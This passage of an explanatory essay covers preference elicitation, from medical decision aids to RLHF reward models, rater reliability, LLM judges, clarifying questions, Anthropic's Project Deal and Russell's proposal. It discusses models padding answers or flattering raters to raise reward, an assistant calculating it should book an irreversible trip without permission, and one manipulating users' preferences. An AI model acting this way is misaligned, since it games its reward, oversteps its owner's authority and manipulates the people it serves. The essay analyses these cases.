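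If treatment stays the same, it is hard to know whether a tool has helped patients get what they want. Their earlier treatment may already have suited them, or the conversations may have been friendlier and better informed without bringing out a preference strong enough to change anyone's mind. Distinguishing the two requires a separate measure of what each patient values.

### A slider between stroke and bleeding

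Values clarification is a lighter form of elicitation, in which people consider how much each outcome matters to them without having to assign it a utility. In *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention*, Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues (2025) tested a version with a single slider that runs from avoiding a stroke to avoiding a bleed. As the user moves the slider towards avoiding a stroke, a pointer moves towards "start anticoagulation".

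The researchers recruited 673 people aged 45 to 64 who did not have atrial fibrillation and asked them to imagine being diagnosed with it. They chose a borderline case in which guidelines do not clearly favour treatment. Participants received text alone, text with a picture of the risk, or text with the picture and the slider.

| | Text | Text and picture | Text, picture and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
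| Answered yes to all four questions about confidence in the decision | 61.2% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Clear about which benefits and risks matter most | 88.2% | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Intention to take an anticoagulant, from 0 to 100 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 51.9 |

None of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant. The slider added almost nothing to the picture, and people who used it were no clearer about what mattered to them than people who had only read the text. Patients facing the actual decision might benefit more, since most participants already felt clear and had no real decision to make.

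The type of picture had a clearer effect. Average intention was 48.8 among participants who saw a gauge with a risk score and 55.4 among those who saw rows of small human figures. A designer who treated the two as interchangeable would have changed some people's decisions without knowing it.

A slider is much easier to use than a standard gamble, but the meaning of its position is unclear. A patient who puts it in the middle might mean that a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, that they want to avoid both, or that they don't know. The pointer's recommendation depends on how the designers chose to translate that position.

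### What the reviews found, and what clinics use

Stacey and colleagues combined 209 trials of patient decision aids, with more than 107,000 participants, in a 2024 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were also about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The evidence on knowledge is very strong. The result for values comes from 21 studies and is harder to interpret, because researchers have to ask people what they value before checking whether a choice matches, and unreliable answers would make that check unreliable.

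Most decision aids combine information with some attention to values, so the Cochrane figures don't show how much the attention to values contributes. A 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues examined this using 43 trials of explicit values clarification exercises. The exercises slightly reduced decisional conflict and lowered the share of people whose choice conflicted with their values by about four percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis did best at matching choices to values. In this method, people rate how important each feature of the options is, and a program calculates which option best fits their ratings.

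That last finding is a reason to keep using calculation despite DARTS II. Multicriteria methods ask patients to rate importance, which people find much easier than answering questions about gambles that risk death, and they still produce a result that patients can compare with their own inclination. However, testing whether choices match values favors these methods. A person who has just seen which option fits their ratings can easily choose it, and researchers will then count the choice as matching their values, even if the ratings were careless.

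Time is a smaller obstacle for these aids than it was for the gambles. In the Cochrane review, aids that people used during a consultation lengthened it by about 1.5 minutes on average, and aids they used beforehand made no clear difference to its length. However, the benefits of an aid may not last. *Impact of a patient decision aid on care among patients* describes a trial in which an aid for atrial fibrillation made treatment more appropriate after three months, but the improvement had disappeared after twelve months.

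Doctors also have to choose to use the tool. *Computer Assist in Prescribing Stroke Preventing Therapy* reports on a decision model that its developers built into electronic health records. The software collected the patient's details automatically and calculated their risks of stroke and bleeding, so using it took the doctor little effort. Prescribing was better than in the control group among patients whose doctors used the model, but not among all patients whose doctors had access to it. The doctors who used it may already have been more careful prescribers.

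## Comparisons by human raters in training language models

Companies that train language models pay raters to judge answers meant for other people, whereas the GP in DARTS II asked patients about their own treatment. The companies then use the judgements to train a system that may serve hundreds of millions of users. Training language models this way is probably the largest use of preference elicitation so far.

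Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

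The main reason for using comparisons, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

Pr(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

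This is the logistic formula for unreliable answers from the housing example, with k set to 1. If 75 of 100 raters prefer a to b, the best-fitting gap is log(75/25), or about 1.1. If 75 of 100 also prefer b to c, then a is 2.2 ahead of c, and the formula predicts that 90 of 100 would choose a over c, although nobody has compared them. The prediction can fail. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores fits those preferences.

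The software then uses the scores to train the language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the software takes two answers from the model and calculates the chance that a rater would prefer the first. If the chance is 75 per cent, it adjusts the model to make the first answer more likely, with a strength of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the chance is 40 per cent, it makes the first answer less likely, with a strength of 0.1.

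A gap between two scores measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much the difference matters to them. If 99 of 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If a medical answer contains a dangerous dose and only 60 of 100 raters prefer the safe version, the gap is 0.4. A standard gamble would show a larger difference for the dangerous dose than for the spelling mistake. Raters can mark one answer as "much better", but Lambert notes that some developers reduce these ratings to a plain choice before fitting the reward model.

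### One hesitant rater or two firm camps

Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose a blunt answer over a gentle one. Each rater might have only a weak preference and pick the blunt answer seven times in ten, or 70 per cent might always want bluntness and 30 per cent always want gentleness. The Bradley-Terry formula scores the blunt answer 0.85 higher in both cases. But a model that is always blunt would disappoint nobody very much in the first case, while in the second it would give nearly a third of its users an answer they firmly reject.

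The theory behind the formula allows both interpretations. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives it from raters who always answer the same comparison the same way, so all the randomness comes from which rater the developer draws. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as whether the rater is rich or poor. A single score then merges the groups without showing that they exist.

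*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that the mix of types among raters cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons alone, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. In the simple example, a developer who recorded who made each choice could also ask the same raters again. Torn raters would repeat their choice 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while firm ones would always repeat it. Agreement between different raters can't distinguish the two cases, because it would be 58 per cent in both.

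### How often raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as a kappa score, which is 0 if raters agree no more than by chance and 1 if they agree completely. Early scores for raw comparisons were low. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for one dataset and 0.389 for another, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.878 for preference data from the same project.

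Most of that difference probably comes from the filtering. The NVIDIA team kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, and then dropped ties. If five raters each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three would choose the same answer, so keeping the three most similar ratings would show perfect agreement even though every choice was random.

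*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Agreement between raters reached 0.890 with similar filtering, although stricter recruitment and better checks may also have helped. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people compared the same 100 pairs of long answers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a related measure.

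Raters also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. If people had settled preferences and made independent slips, 68 per cent agreement would mean that they chose wrongly one time in five. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Wharton's students, who compared schedules twice in one session, were more consistent, at 85 per cent.

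Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two public datasets. One rater scored a model's reply to "Hello", the same offer of help on three occasions, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and rated the same request in different words 0. These are extreme cases. Of 281 ratings of equivalent pairs of prompts in the harm data, 71 per cent differed by no more than 15 points.

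The contradictions may not average out. Consistent raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful than inconsistent raters did, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. However, a rater who scores nearly everything 100 will also look perfectly consistent, so some of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings could come from how people use the scale.

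### Time, money and tired raters

CH-Wang and colleagues' raters took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare two long answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid $28 to $90 an hour for the 233,319 comparisons they collected in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. At those rates, a seven-minute comparison costs about $3 to $10. Lambert puts the usual price at between $1 and more than $10. At $1 to $10 each, one of the smaller contracts he describes, worth about $500,000, would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. He thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on comparisons they never use in a final model.

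Asking raters for reasons adds little time. When CH-Wang and colleagues' raters also marked the passages they liked or disliked and said why, each pair took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained a model on the improvements. Human judges clearly preferred this model to one trained on the plain comparisons. Reasons were similarly useful in Burke's test on Entree's diners.

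There is less evidence on fatigue. The reviewers in *WarBias* (2026) checked test items about stereotypes, which is a different task from comparing answers. All six who reviewed 40 or more items rejected fewer after their twentieth item than before it. They may have become tired, or more confident about what was acceptable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit comparisons for such changes, which could affect the reward model and, through it, the finished system.

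### Long answers, flattery and missing choices

Raters may reward qualities that the developer doesn't want. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of a French government website where people choose between two models' answers, warns that longer and more confident answers may win without being better, and that some users may not read both answers.

Training can turn a mild bias into a large effect. For example, if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time when it is twice as long, the extra length is worth 0.4 on the reward scale. If the reward model extends this pattern, an answer four times as long gains 0.8, while correcting a factual error that 65 per cent of raters notice gains only 0.6. The language model can then score higher by padding its answer than by correcting the error.

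A developer can measure the effect of length and subtract it, but Lambert considers flattery harder to deal with. When a rater prefers an answer that agrees with them, the developer can't tell whether it was flattering or correct without knowing whether the rater was right. Lambert asks whether someone other than the prompt's author should judge the answers, but the author can't easily continue a conversation while waiting for someone else's verdict.

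Comparisons also give no information about answers that raters were not shown. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers they preferred to everyday prompts, and ran the same prompts through 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. A grieving user who wanted religious comfort might see four secular answers and have to choose one. FlatFinder's users had the same difficulty when all the flats on the screen were alike.

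As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" instead of sampling four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

### What developers use instead of raters

A language model can compare two answers for less than a cent, according to Lambert. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three such judges. They agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time and with each other about 80 per cent. If their disagreements with people were independent, they would agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time. Human error could explain part of this gap, but even if one human answer in five were wrong, independent judges would agree only 72 per cent of the time. The judges therefore seem to share some mistakes, which using a panel of them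 would not remove. They also favoured whichever answer came second.

Model judges do worse when the right choice depends on the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each pair contained one answer that drew on the participant's personal history and one that did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personal answer in 39 per cent of cases and the plain one in 42 per cent. A model judge chose the personal answer much more often than people did, and predicted their clear preferences only 59.6 per cent of the time, even though it could read the same history.

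Developers can also write down principles and have a model apply them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits Bai and colleagues with an early version of AI feedback in 2022, which used a model's judgements for harmlessness and people's for helpfulness. Written principles can be inspected, but they record what the developer wants. They don't show whether users agree, or how users would balance honesty against kindness.

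For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can confirm that a sum is right or, in Lambert's example, that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. But it can't check whether anyone would enjoy the poem. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the pace and plot of a story.

User feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, comes from the people the system is meant to serve. But it leaves out everyone who doesn't press a button, and a thumbs-up can't show whether the advice was correct. It also shares a weakness with viewing time, since people may like an answer that leaves them worse off.

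Combining human and model labels may work better than using either alone. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels everything and people label only the cases where its labels look least reliable. It reports that models trained this way beat models trained entirely on human labels, with people labelling only 6 to 7 per cent of the items. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that synthetic ones perform about as well.

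### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers often pick pairs of answers at random. They could need fewer comparisons if they chose more informative pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, ran a kind of Swiss-system tournament between answers, pairing those whose comparison should yield the most information. This method did significantly better than others when the number of comparisons was small.

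Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a reward model with several output networks, whose disagreements show where it is uncertain. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to another. If every output network gives 50 per cent, the answers are probably about equally good, and another comparison will add little. If half of the networks give 90 per cent and half give 10 per cent, one comparison could settle which half is right. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000.

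A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, made those comparisons in place of people. It followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the data did not reflect the fatigue or changes of mind that affect human raters. The larger saving the researchers project, a thousandfold at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. Their method could also overlook the two camps. If half the population prefers blunt answers and half prefers gentle ones, all the output networks will eventually give 50 per cent, and the program will stop requesting comparisons on a difference that matters a great deal to each user.

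### Models that ask the user

A language model can instead ask the person it is helping. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat such clarifying questions as a value-of-information problem, much as Boutilier did. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details from an assistant, and had it question a simulated user before describing the picture. Training rewarded the assistant for each hidden detail it recovered. With one question allowed per hidden detail, it recovered 28 per cent of these details before training and 78 per cent after. Training made almost no difference when the assistant could ask no questions, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

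The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, asked for a picture like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. This is unusually good evidence that practice on simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the participants had the target in front of them, so they didn't need to work out what they wanted.

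In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 participants compared direct answers with follow-up questions and most often preferred the direct answer. They were more receptive to follow-up questions when the user was asking for advice about a dilemma.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that a professional could install within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations. They were most likely to miss an error in the part of the decision they had just been asked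 about. For example, a recommended lock could come with professional installation but miss the one-week deadline.

The design doesn't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of receiving a more personal recommendation, though in practice the two occur together. A designer who measures only satisfaction would count the questions as a success.

### Ten minutes of questions, then a week of bargaining

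The language-model bidding proxies described earlier served simulated bidders. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a similar approach with 69 employees and their real belongings. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. Separate copies of Claude then bargained with one another for a week, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

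Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. All the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and each had $100 to spend, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had apparently inferred his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who owns the first. Spectrum bidders need package bids because the value of a licence similarly depends on which other licences they win.

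Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A user may therefore be satisfied with a poor deal, and asking them won't reveal the loss.

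### Russell's proposal

RLHF uses human feedback during training, but then treats the reward model's scores as the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out not knowing what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Because it would stay uncertain about those preferences, it would have a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off.

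For example, an assistant is considering a holiday booking that it can't cancel. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would like the trip, an outcome worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that they would hate it, an outcome worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0.

Book at once: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Ask first, with a reliable owner: 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6

Ask first, with an owner who errs one time in five: 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.4

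Asking is better even if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, but not if the assistant is 90 per cent sure. Booking at once is then worth 0.8, while asking the error-prone owner is worth 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.7, so by its own calculation the assistant does better to book without permission. Uncertainty therefore protects people only while the machine is unsure enough, and only if it doesn't dismiss their objections as mistakes. A designer could require permission regardless, but the protection would then come from that rule rather than from the machine's uncertainty.

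### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

One objection is that people often have no preference until someone asks, so there may be no settled opinion for a model to be uncertain about. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to the same answer. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

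Defenders can argue that an unstable preference still carries information. Someone who chooses an answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on that. They also accept that many comparisons involve one clearly better answer. They object to treating random scores for a greeting as weak preferences, and to teaching a model the effects of wording. More elaborate statistical models could allow for some of these effects, but developers would first need to detect them by repeating or rewording questions, and a small set of repeats would be enough to start.

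Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system fitted to a person's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Russell's machine could easily handle new tastes in music by continuing to learn. It is less clear what it should do when Ana, the user of the video app, asks at noon for an early night but at midnight wants another video, because more data won't decide which request should count.

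The difficulty is worse if the machine causes the change in preferences. Suppose an assistant has a 40 per cent chance of helping someone to take up running, but could easily persuade them that they would rather watch television, which it can provide 90 per cent of the time. If the designer scores the assistant by what the person wants afterwards, it will score higher by persuading them. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

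Scoring the assistant by the person's original preferences would remove its incentive to change them. The same rule would also penalize a teacher whose pupil comes to love a subject they once found dull. A designer could instead allow only influence the person would approve of if they understood it, but this requires another judgement about what the person would want.

A deeper objection is that preferences are a poor target even when they are stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues against using them as the foundation for what an AI system should do. Some preferences are malicious, some rest on false beliefs, and a choice between two answers doesn't show the values behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose holding an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that are negotiated by the people it affects.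 *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly questions whether preference data represents human values, and whether fitting a model to it makes the model safe.

Russell acknowledges several of these problems, including malicious preferences and preferences that change. He also uses "preference" to mean what a person would want for their whole future, taking into account everything they care about. A rater's choice between two answers is only weak evidence of that. Negotiated standards would avoid some of the difficulty, because a doctor can follow the rules of the profession without knowing each patient's utility function. But those rules require the doctor to find out what the patient wants, and the people negotiating them would still have to say what they want from a doctor.
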